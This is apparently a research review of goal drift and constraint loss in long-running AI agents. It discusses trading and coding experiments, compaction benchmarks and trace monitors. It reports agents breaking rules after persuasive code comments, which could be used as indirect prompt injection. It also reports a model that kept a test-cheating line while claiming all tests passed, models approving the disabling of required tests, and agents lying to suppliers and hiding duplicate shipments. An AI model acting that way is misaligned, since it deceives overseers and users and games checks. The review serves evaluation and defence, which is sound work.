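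In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini completed a temporary phase of 16 or 32 steps and then 10 more steps before a newer model took over. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the system goal within 10 steps. It was also the only model that resisted inherited drift in every version of the trading experiment.

Some of this inherited drift comes from the portfolio the successor takes over. It is full of the wrong stocks, so the successor starts with a bad score and has to sell them to improve it. The models that bought the right stocks but kept the old ones failed less severely than those that adopted the predecessor's goal. Similarly, if the company replaced its documentation agent with another model on Wednesday, it would want to know whether the new agent had made further edits to the source code or had only failed to undo the earlier ones.

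To test whether models are especially likely to follow their own history, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the GPT and Gemini models switched to the emissions goal at once. So did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote in one run: "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Nobody had told the models about the change, so their context made it look as if they had disobeyed for 15 quarters. An operator who changed an agent's goal would normally tell it so, which should make switching easier.

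Menon and colleagues tested whether models that reliably rank the system prompt above other messages also resist drift. They added a user message that ordered the agent to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had inherited drift readily. The Gemini models almost always obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several experiments. The relationship is uncertain with so few models, but operators clearly can't substitute a test of contradictory instructions for a drift test.

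In the emergency room simulation, the agent has to put insured patients first while it receives messages about deaths among the critically ill. Most newer models kept to their goal, but the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Inherited drift was much rarer than in the trading simulation, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure.

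Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, that the runs may have differed in length, or that the models' values may have affected the results. The queue may also be easier to repair because patients leave it at most steps, while a bad stock stays in the portfolio until someone sells it. The researchers ran only five seeds per emergency-room experiment, so they could easily have missed small differences. Still, a model's resistance to inherited drift in one job is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

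Researchers have used the same method to study deliberate sabotage. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to undermine safety research and found no case of a model starting to do so unprompted. In a separate test, they placed the models in runs where earlier actions had already begun to undermine the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the second test less direct evidence, because models may never encounter such contexts in real use. It argues that the test is still useful where several models work in one research environment and one could take over another's run.

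### Rules that oppose security and privacy

Coding agents face competing goals in a more realistic setting, because codebases contain many comments expressing people's opinions. Saebo and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, with a system prompt rule favouring one value over another. They also tested the opposite rule for each pair of values.

| Values | One rule | The opposite rule |
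|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Export user records without anonymizing them | Anonymize every record |
| Convenience and security | Write the passwords of test accounts into the source code | Keep them out of the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on the login check made at the gateway | Check the user's login again before each sensitive operation |

In half of the conditions, the agent encountered code comments that argued against the rule as it worked through its 12 programming requests. The comments ranged from a friendly tip by a fellow developer to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law.

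GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules far more often when the rules conflicted with security or privacy. When told to export raw records, GPT-5 mini always did so without comments, but it anonymized them in nearly every run when the comments favored privacy. When told to anonymize the records, both models almost always did, regardless of the comments. The clearest trend was for the rule to rely on the gateway's login check. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of the ten runs at the start and in all ten by step 9. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, but chance can't plausibly explain the rise from zero. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke this rule, so the asymmetry depends on the rule as well as the model.

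Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern. It broke the rule to anonymize records when comments contained the argument that raw data was more useful, and told the user it was exporting the records "without anonymization". The researchers suggest that this model may have received weaker safety training. An agent's trained dispositions seem to determine which arguments work on it, and an operator can't assume that they make it cautious.

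The violations may have increased because the sessions grew longer or because the agents had read more comments. The design can't fully separate these explanations, since new comments arrived throughout the run. But most violation rates stayed near zero without the comments, which suggests that the repeated arguments in them mattered more than session length.

The strongest comments contain orders as well as arguments. One is worded as a mandatory notice, effective immediately, that forbids the exact setting the system prompt requires. An engineer who found such a notice would probably stop and ask which rule applied, but the test doesn't score refusals, so an agent gets no credit for stopping. Obeying the notice, like obeying the engineer's comment discussed earlier, could count as indirect prompt injection. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can add comments to a codebase could invent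 a security concern and use it to turn an agent against its instructions.

### When nobody states the limits

The agents in these experiments all had explicit instructions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) varied whether the instructions included the agent's limits. The agent works for a simulated asset manager in Hong Kong with 38 employees and has to email clients their quarterly results. One prompt restricts the emails to existing clients who count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. The other describes the agent's role only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. In the main comparison, 14 of the firm's 415 contacts meet all three conditions.

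Each time the agent reports that it has finished, a manager complains that it has reached too few people. This can happen up to six times. The most forceful message includes the line "I need a serious number by end of day." The manager never names a group to add and never lifts a restriction. This kind of pressure is closer to ordinary office life than a stream of hostile news articles is.

The agent emailed people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt included the limits and in 13 of 15 when it didn't. If the limits made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in 400. Voroshilov's abstract reports 2 runs instead of 4 for the prompt with limits, but that figure comes from a milder condition with three complaints.

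The largest run reached 220 people. The paper gives the share without demonstrable consent as 94%, but its own count of these people is 131, or 60%. The 94% figure matches the share who failed at least one of the three conditions.

It is unclear how much of this was drift, because Voroshilov did not run the vague prompt without the complaints. The agent might have emailed unsuitable people anyway. If so, the vague prompt was at fault, and the agent did not drift. Either way, the remedy is to write the limits into the prompt, which an operator can do in a few minutes.

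How much drift the experiment finds also depends on which actions count as drift. In all 15 runs with each prompt, the agent searched for contacts outside the permitted group. Voroshilov calls this query drift and distinguishes it from action drift, in which the agent sends the emails. Counting every such search as drift seems too strict, because a manager had just asked whether there was anyone else, and the agent may have needed to look before explaining that there was not. Searches are still a useful warning, since an operator who checked only the emails would not know how close the agent came to sending improper ones in the 11 runs where it sent none.

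When the agent did widen its search, the condition it dropped depended on the data. In the main dataset, it dropped the investor condition and kept the consent condition. In another, where dropping the investor condition would have added only a few people, it dropped the consent condition in every run. Voroshilov concludes that the legal importance of a condition didn't affect the agent's choice. His figures don't quite support this, because in the main dataset the agent would have reached more people by dropping the consent condition (140) than by dropping the investor condition (94). It seems to have dropped the consent condition only when dropping the investor condition would have added too few people.

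He then added four controls to the vague prompt: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a restricted search tool, a check before each email and a log. With all four, the agent never emailed anyone outside the group. With an unrestricted search tool, it widened its search in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to send an improper email. Repeating the purpose may therefore work better than stating it once, though the difference between 0 and 4 runs out of 15 could be due to chance.

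The evidence is narrow because almost all of it comes from one model, deepseek-chat, with two further runs on GPT-4o. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, though he reports his own mistakes in useful detail. In one early version of the simulation, a widened search returned only the 50 most suitable contacts, so the agent could not have reached the others even if it had tried. A drift test on that version would have found no drift only because of this limit. He discarded 51 runs because of such faults.

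### Models released since mid-2026

The models in these trading and coding experiments are now old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones in November, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its benchmark measures teamwork, but some of the tasks closely resemble the experiments on inherited drift and pressure.

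In the takeover tasks, a weaker model has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record, and the model being tested takes over the session. The tested model passes if it repairs the work and reports the problem honestly. Wu and colleagues score a model only on tasks it can solve alone, so its failures are less likely to be due to a lack of ability. The five models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the takeovers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%.

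Most failures involved code. In 44 of the 56 coding takeovers that these models failed, the cheat was still there at the end. The new model often noticed it. In one case, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 said the test contained a typo, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the test fail.

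Wu and colleagues also showed the new model a list of the changes its predecessor had made. An edited test file then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to cheat on a particular test survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. A list of changes would probably help the documentation agent's successor find an edited source file, but the successor might still decide to keep the edit.

Pressure from teammates also still sways some of these models. In one task, a teammate asks the agent to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. With 15 neutral teammates it approved in 8%, so group size did not cause the increase. Claude Fable 5.1's approval rate rose from 0% to 11% when 16 teammates backed the request, and the other three models never approved.

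These tasks last three to eight rounds of conversation. They show that inherited misconduct and pressure can still affect the newest models, but not whether the effect grows over hours or days of work.

### What two goals and a script can show

Opposing goals make drift easy to measure. Every purchase in the trading simulation serves one goal or the other, so a program can score it without judging the agent's intentions. With a script, researchers can also repeat a run with and without the pressure, or give every model the same history. These comparisons allowed them to show that a stronger prompt or a different history changes what an agent does.

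The drawback is that the researchers decide in advance what counts as drift. In the trading simulation, any concession to the competing goal counts, even if it might be a sensible adaptation. Arike and colleagues tried to make this fair by using messages whose arguments had nothing to do with the system goal, such as the needs of pensioners. But some of the messages come from clients who may take their money elsewhere, and an agent told to minimize emissions might reasonably worry that a fund without clients can't buy clean stocks. Real goals have many such connections, and good work often requires a compromise that a score based on two opposing goals would count as partial drift.

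A score based only on the outcome can also hide a slow or inefficient recovery. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which agents had high success rates after their objective changed but took a long time to adapt or repeated a lot of work.

A drift score depends on the script as much as on the agent. Nobody knows how many hostile emails in a simulation match the pressure an agent would face in a real office, so a score of 0.5 or a violation rate of 40% does not predict how often an agent will drift in use. Some agents may also recognize that they are in a test. Menon and colleagues saw this in a few transcripts and suggest that such an agent might follow the latest instruction to show its flexibility, which would make the test exaggerate drift. An agent could equally behave better because it suspects it is being watched. Wu and colleagues make their script a little more natural by having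 the teammate choose its next line based on the agent's reply.

A drift score of zero is even harder to interpret. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed almost no drift in most of it. Several newer models then scored near zero under the original pressure, which on its own would have suggested they were robust, but they drifted as soon as they had to continue another model's run.

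The results probably transfer best to rules that are also binary in the real job, like a ban on writing passwords into the source code or, for the documentation agent, a ban on editing files outside its folder. The company could test such a rule by the same method with pressures from its own work, such as failed builds, a colleague's comment asking for a fix, or a session inherited from an agent that had already edited the source code. A test of this kind would be harder to build for the goal of keeping the documentation useful, because that goal has no clear opposite.

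## Experiments with rules that fade during long sessions

An agent can stop following a rule even when no one argues against it. In most of the experiments below, the agent receives a rule early on, does some harmless work, and then gets an ordinary request to which the rule still applies. Constraint loss occurs when the agent carries out the request as though the rule did not exist. A documentation agent with this fault would still correct pages diligently after several days, but would no longer stay out of the source code.

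### Rules that a summary leaves out

Chen built ConstraintRot, a June 2026 benchmark, to test how compacting an agent's history affects the rules it was given. Each of its nine scenarios begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent works through a series of harmless turns, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the rule prohibits, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request contains everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information.

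Across seven models, no runs broke the rule with the full history in context, but 30% did after a single compaction. Each figure comes from 189 of the experiment's 1,323 runs, which were split across seven conditions. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs, and GLM-5.1 in none. When Chen repeated the comparison on five of the models with twice as many runs per model, violations rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

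The violations depend almost entirely on whether the rule is still in the summary. A language model judged whether the rule had survived in 405 compacted contexts, including some from runs with an attacker. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 contexts where it had survived, but broke it 38% of the time in the other 315. To test whether the rule's absence caused the violations, Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of about 5,900 tokens, so length alone does not explain the violations.

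An agent whose rule has disappeared seems to behave much like one that never had it. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the models took the prohibited action in 47% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took it more often after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%), and Chen concludes that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. But each condition had only 27 runs, so the difference, 16 runs versus 10, could easily be chance.

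To find out which component was at fault, Chen had three models write summaries for one another in the five company-policy scenarios. The table gives the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked like the most obedient agent because of its own summaries. When another model wrote the summary, GLM broke the rule in about half of its runs. The summarizer affects the violation rate more than the agent does, but agents also differ in what they do once a rule is gone. Averaged over agents, the violation rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranges from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. Chen's conclusion that violations track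 the summarizer and not the agent is therefore slightly too strong.

The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the five company policies but by only 6 points for the four safety norms. The policies covered outside email, spending limits, reporting channels, server regions and the language of messages. Two of the safety norms, on disclosing a customer's social security number and disabling audit logs, showed no increase. Models learn to avoid such actions in training, so they can refuse even when the rule is missing. Training doesn't teach them that purchases above $100 need approval at one particular firm. An evaluator who tested only obvious safety norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations. The documentation agent's folder rule is a company policy and is vulnerable in the same way, because editing source code is normally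 acceptable for a coding model.

### How much depends on the compaction

Chen deliberately made the summaries short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The rules averaged about 47 tokens, so a 15-word summary was too short to include one verbatim. The headline figure of 30% therefore applies to tight summaries, and a harness that allows longer ones should do better. However, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction, and a week-long job may well go through more.

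The position of the rule also matters. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but they rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The documentation agent's folder rule is probably safe from this fault if it is in the system prompt, but a rule that an engineer adds in conversation on Wednesday, such as "don't mention the export feature yet", is not.

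One common strategy, which keeps the oldest and newest turns and removes the middle, produced no violations, but in ConstraintRot the rule is always in the oldest turn. Wednesday's rule would be in the middle, so this strategy would remove it. Keeping only the most recent messages was the worst strategy, with violations in 38% of runs.

In small tests, constraint loss also occurred outside Chen's own harness, in software that developers use. With LangMem, a library for managing agents' memory, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time.

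### Pinned rules

The obvious fix is to exempt rules from compaction. In Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, the harness copies each rule into a protected store, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The larger repeat had no violations in 270 runs, which puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the violation rate if the runs are independent. But the runs cover only nine scenarios, so the true limit is higher.

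Pinning rules could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen tested seven permitted requests that resembled the prohibited ones, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in their ordinary context. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. It takes a few dozen tokens per rule, so there is little reason not to use it.

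The harness can protect a rule that it can quote, such as "Change no file outside this folder", but not an unstated wish that the documentation should remain useful. Somebody also has to recognize a sentence as a rule first, which is harder for a remark in a conversation than for a line in a policy document.

Outside text can also cause constraint loss, because a summarizer reads the documents and tool results an agent has collected, and their content can influence what the summary leaves out. Text that imitates an operator can weaken even a pinned rule. Chen considers this an open problem as long as an operator's authority exists only as words in the context.

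### Prohibitions and requirements

A model can also break rules while it still has their full text. In April 2026, Gamage reported 4,416 trials in which 12 models helped debug a web application. On the second turn, the model read a file containing eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a written account of the incident, and a program checked the reply against all eight rules.

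In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. However, he has separate results for each rule from only four models, and these are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. The table shows compliance with four of the rules at turns 5 and 25, in the trials without extra tool descriptions.

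| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |

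Most of the decline in compliance came from the ban on bullet points. Apart from Mistral's use of code blocks, compliance with the other prohibitions never fell below 87%. Qwen 3.5 failed one of the requirements, the audit tag, more often than not. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. Gamage does not know why, but Gemma's results show that a long conversation does not always weaken a rule.

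All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage chose them because a program can check them exactly, and he argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password". Chen's results give reason to doubt the comparison, since models kept following several safety norms even after losing the text of the rule. Training supports a ban on revealing passwords but not a ban on bullet points, so the formatting rules are probably more like a company's arbitrary policies than its security rules. Gamage says that nobody has yet tested the comparison.

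Gamage attributes the asymmetry to attention. As the conversation grows, the rule competes with more text, and a prohibition has to overcome the model's habits every time. But if the model copies its earlier replies, that would also explain much of the asymmetry. A model that includes the incident number in every reply has a growing series of examples to continue, whereas a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban. Once a list has appeared, it becomes an example to copy, much as earlier trades did in the experiments on inherited drift. Copying could even explain the audit tag, because a model that omits it early has few examples to follow. Gamage acknowledges that his design cannot separate the two explanations.

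An operator shouldn't treat compliance with visible requirements as a sign that the model is following its other rules. At turn 13, Mistral included the incident number in every reply and used bullet points in 63% of them.

### Rules that fail after a change of subject

Shen and colleagues tested rules with more serious consequences. Their benchmark, SCARBench (October 2026), contains 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In each one, a well-meaning user attaches a condition to a risky request, such as making a backup before deleting a file. About 6,000 tokens of conversation on harmless subjects, like the literature of Kyoto or Bauhaus architecture, separate the first request from its resumption. The context is not compacted, so it still contains the condition word for word.

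The GHOST rate is the share of matched pairs in which the agent broke the condition only when nobody repeated it. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, and the other models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

Shen and colleagues also ran each scenario with a short history, so they can check whether models simply treat a repeated request that omits the backup as a changed request. With a short history, GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs, whether or not the user repeated the backup condition. With a long history, the rate was still 1.0% when the user repeated the condition, but 12.4% when the user did not. The rate therefore rose only when a long history was combined with an unrepeated condition. Safe completions showed a similar pattern in all seven models, with an extra loss of between 5 and 37 percentage points under that combination.

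Given these results, Chen's can't establish that agents will follow a rule as long as it stays in the context. Agents with the full history never broke a rule in ConstraintRot, but recent models in SCARBench failed to apply rules that they could still read. Interruptions may explain the difference, since Shen and colleagues have the agent leave the task and come back to it. Long jobs contain many such interruptions; the documentation agent, for example, might spend a day on a tutorial and then resume its corrections.

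SCARBench also complicates the distinction between prohibitions and requirements, because agents fail to follow "make a backup first" even though it is a requirement. Unlike Gamage's incident number, a backup does not appear in every reply, so the agent has no run of examples to continue. The rule could also be written as a prohibition, "never delete a file without a backup". Whether the agent has recently acted on a rule may matter more than whether the rule is worded as a prohibition or a requirement.

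### Restoring rules and checking actions

To prevent these failures, Shen and colleagues built STAR-Guard, which has two layers. When a user states a rule, a language model records when the rule applies and what it requires. When a later request matches, the system adds the rule to that request. An ordinary program then checks each action the agent proposes, and can block the action or carry out a missing step first, such as making the backup.

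With both layers, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. If the repetitions of each scenario add little information, 103 clean scenarios put the upper limit on its violation rate at about 2.9%. The researchers tested the layers separately only on Qwen3.5-4B:

| Protection | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
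| Restored rules only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checked actions only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Each layer alone achieved most of the reduction in unsafe completions. A general reminder was much less effective, leaving them at 28.0%, and a method based on summarizing the conversation raised them to 35.3%. A method that received the correct rule in advance reduced them to 0.4%. The hard part seems to be finding the applicable rule, since the model usually follows it once it is next to the request. Gamage also recommends repeating rules at intervals and states in his abstract that this restores compliance, but he reports no experiment on it.

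The evidence for STAR-Guard covers only one form of rule, because every SCARBench rule requires one action before another. The checking layer can also hide drift from a test. If a program makes the missing backup, the final state looks safe even though the agent proposed to delete the file without one. A test should therefore record both what the agent proposed and what the harness allowed.

### The shape of the decline

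An operator who knew how compliance declines could extrapolate from a short test to a long job. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, proposes a simple curve for success at tasks. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability r, it completes H dependent steps with probability

P(success) = r^H

This is the same hazard formula, where r is the chance of getting through one step. Mittal ran nine mostly older models on tasks such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain of links. The geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

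On the chain of links, the only task in which agents chose their own tool calls, some strong models declined more abruptly. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 100% of runs at four steps, 67% at eight and 27% at sixteen. A constant r that gives 67% at eight steps would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen. Each figure apparently comes from only 15 runs, but the pattern suggests that a perfect score on a short test is not reliable evidence of how a model will do on a longer one.

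Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and infers that the hazard rises as a run goes on. This doesn't follow, because agents rarely recovered from an error. A mistake in an early balance made later balances wrong too, so average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant. His projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable. He predicts 42% success over eight steps from an r of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

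When Mittal gave agents a shortened history, as compaction does, their success declined faster as the number of steps grew. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with each doubling of the steps, compared with 0.44 when agents had the full history. Shortening the context can evidently hurt performance on the task as well as adherence to the rules. But Mittal measured whether agents got the right answer, so his results are not direct evidence about constraint loss.

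Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift has to keep growing. At each turn they compare the model under test with GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. They measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

where q_t(y) and p_t(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to a possible next token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. D_t is 0 if the models agree exactly. It then changes from turn to turn according to

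D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is a systematic tendency, η_t is random noise and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g pushes high values down and low values up, D_t settles around an equilibrium. To estimate that level, the researchers fit a line a + bD_t to the change at each turn and find where it crosses zero, at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

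The evidence for an equilibrium is weak. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, and in the more realistic of the two experiments the models played customers, not agents. Noise alone would also produce a downward-sloping line, because an unusually high value at one turn tends to be followed by a lower one whether or not anything pulls it back. GPT-4.1 is also a questionable reference for rule-following, because the divergence would be zero if both models ignored a rule in the same way. In Gamage's longer conversations, Mistral and Qwen were still getting worse between turns 20 and 25.

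Even if drift levels off, the cumulative risk of a violation can keep growing. If an agent has the same nonzero chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity, its probability of finishing a run without a violation falls geometrically as opportunities accumulate. For a rule that protects something irreplaceable, that probability matters more than the level of drift.

Constraint loss through compaction follows another pattern. The rule works until a summary omits it, and later summaries cannot restore it because it is no longer in the text they are made from. The risk should therefore rise in steps, one for each compaction. Chen's 78% failure rate after four rounds is consistent with a constant 32% chance of failure per round. No single curve describes all these cases, so an evaluator should track hours, compactions, tokens since the rule last appeared, and opportunities to break it.

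### A simulated year in business

Long runs do not always end in decline. *Vending-Bench* (2025) was an early test of whether agents could stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine business. Every model derailed in some runs, for instance by forgetting orders, and the failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts each agent with $500 and scores its bank balance after a simulated year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, but the gap now seems to be due more to business skill than to coherence.

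The balance is a poor measure of drift, whether it is high or low. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected throughout that it was in a test, placed small orders and bargained weakly. It may have been too cautious, but it had not lost track of its goal. Successful agents, on the other hand, can behave badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, so memory can evidently preserve bad rules for months as well as good ones.

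Vending-Bench 2 shows that some agents can pursue one goal through thousands of messages, but it can't detect whether they stop following their rules along the way. Agents are scored on their final bank balance, so one that stopped keeping a promise in March might score higher as a result.

### Drift, forgetting or a faulty harness

Constraint loss is a form of goal drift that can result from forgetting or from harness faults. In ConstraintRot, the harness was mainly at fault, since the agents obeyed the rule whenever it was in their context. In SCARBench, the rule was not lost to a summary, so the model could still read it but failed to apply it. This can reasonably be called forgetting, as long as the word doesn't imply that the rule was missing from the context.

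Neither experiment gives much reason to think the agents had acquired a new aim. They obeyed again once someone restated the rule, which an agent with a different objective would have less reason to do. In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, by contrast, agents read arguments against rules that were still in their system prompts and then broke those rules. Restating a rule would probably help less there.

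An evaluator can find the cause by running the same late request in several versions:

| Version of the run | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|
| The user has just repeated the rule | The agent cannot follow the rule, or something outweighs it |
| The full history contains the rule | The model fails to apply a rule it can read |
| The harness has compacted the history | The summary lost the rule, if the agent obeyed with the full history |
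| The evaluator has put the rule back into the compacted history | The summary has some other fault |
| Nobody has stated the rule | The model does this by default |

The last version shows whether the agent had any inclination to break the rule in the first place.

To tell whether the agent forgot the rule or disregarded it, the evaluator could also pause a copy of the run just before the violation and ask the agent which files it may edit. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent forgot, but a right answer would be harder to interpret because the question might remind the agent of the rule.

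The company should test the agent, summarizer, harness and memory together. A clean result for the model alone would not have predicted GLM's behaviour with another model's summaries. The company should put the folder rule in a protected part of the prompt, then test it after several compactions and again after the agent has returned from an unrelated job. The test should also include a rule that someone adds in the middle of the week, since that kind is most likely to disappear. If the company later switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries, it needs to run the test again, even though the agent has not changed.

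## What a trace can show about an agent's goal

In a test, evaluators choose the rule and control the agent's history. In ordinary use, the company often has one trace per job and nothing to compare it with. It may want to learn from that trace whether the agent broke a rule, whether it was still doing the task its operators had authorized, and what it was trying to achieve.

Each of these questions takes more evidence to answer than the one before. A log of edits and a list of authorized changes are enough to show that the documentation agent broke its folder rule. To tell whether it is still correcting outdated pages, a reader also needs the task description, the earlier steps and some sign of which pages are finished. To identify the agent's goal, the reader needs all of that and some assumption about the agent's competence, and preferably also evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

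A broken rule is weak evidence that an agent's goal has changed. Cao and colleagues took 600 runs in which an agent had exceeded its authorization and had three language models judge whether the first improper action advanced the user's task. By majority vote, it did in 97.4% of the runs. The judges agreed with each other 92.4% of the time, but they gave nearly every run the same label, so chance alone would produce about 92.0% agreement. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.045. The judges therefore support the claim that most overreach serves the task, but they can't reliably identify the few runs in which the agent was pursuing something else, which are the runs an operator would most want to find.

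### Single steps and whole runs

The simplest kind of monitor looks for suspicious steps. To test this, He and colleagues built 108 pairs of runs on operating-system tasks. The runs in each pair start the same way, but one later turns to installing a backdoor, stealing data, securing lasting access or deleting logs, using only ordinary tools. Three small language models then scored every step on nine measures, including how complex the command looked, how much it changed the system, and whether it acted on files that earlier steps had revealed.

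He and colleagues report the results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen step from a drifting run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen step from a benign run. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The best of the 27 combinations of measure and model reached 73.49%. Command complexity was close to guessing, at 47% to 56%.

The researchers then had the same models score each action for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence, and reduced each run to a single score close to that of its worst step. These scores separated drifting from benign runs with an AUC of 97.45% to 98.86%. The researchers conclude that the information about drift lies in how the prefix, everything the agent has done so far, relates to the task.

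The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The single-step study labels every step of a drifting run as drifting, even those before the drift began. These early steps match the benign run, so no detector could tell them apart. If drift began halfway through on average, even a perfect step detector would reach an AUC of only about 75%. Some of the nine measures, including the best one, also took recent history into account. A fairer test would have reduced the nine measures to one number per run in the same way.

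### A monitor for role, goal and evidence

RGE, the main contribution of He et al., is a trace-only monitor that works while the agent is running. It uses the task description, the actions and their results, but not the agent's reasoning or activations, so a company could use it with any agent.

Before the run starts, a language model reads the task and lists what must become true for the task to be complete, usually two to six items, along with the evidence that would confirm each one. After every step, the model fills in a form with a fixed choice of answers. It records, for example, whether the action fits the agent's role, whether the task calls for the object it acts on, and whether the step widens the scope of the work. The rest is arithmetic. The monitor converts the answers into three deviations between 0 and 1, r for role, g for goal and e for evidence, and combines them:

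u_t = 0.34 r_t + 0.33 g_t + 0.33 e_t + 0.25 φ_t

s_t = 0.85 s_{t−1} + u_t

The term φ_t is positive only when all three deviations exceed 0.40. Small deviations add up in the running total s_t, while older ones fade. The monitor raises an alarm when s_t passes 0.65, and a few other rules can also trigger one.

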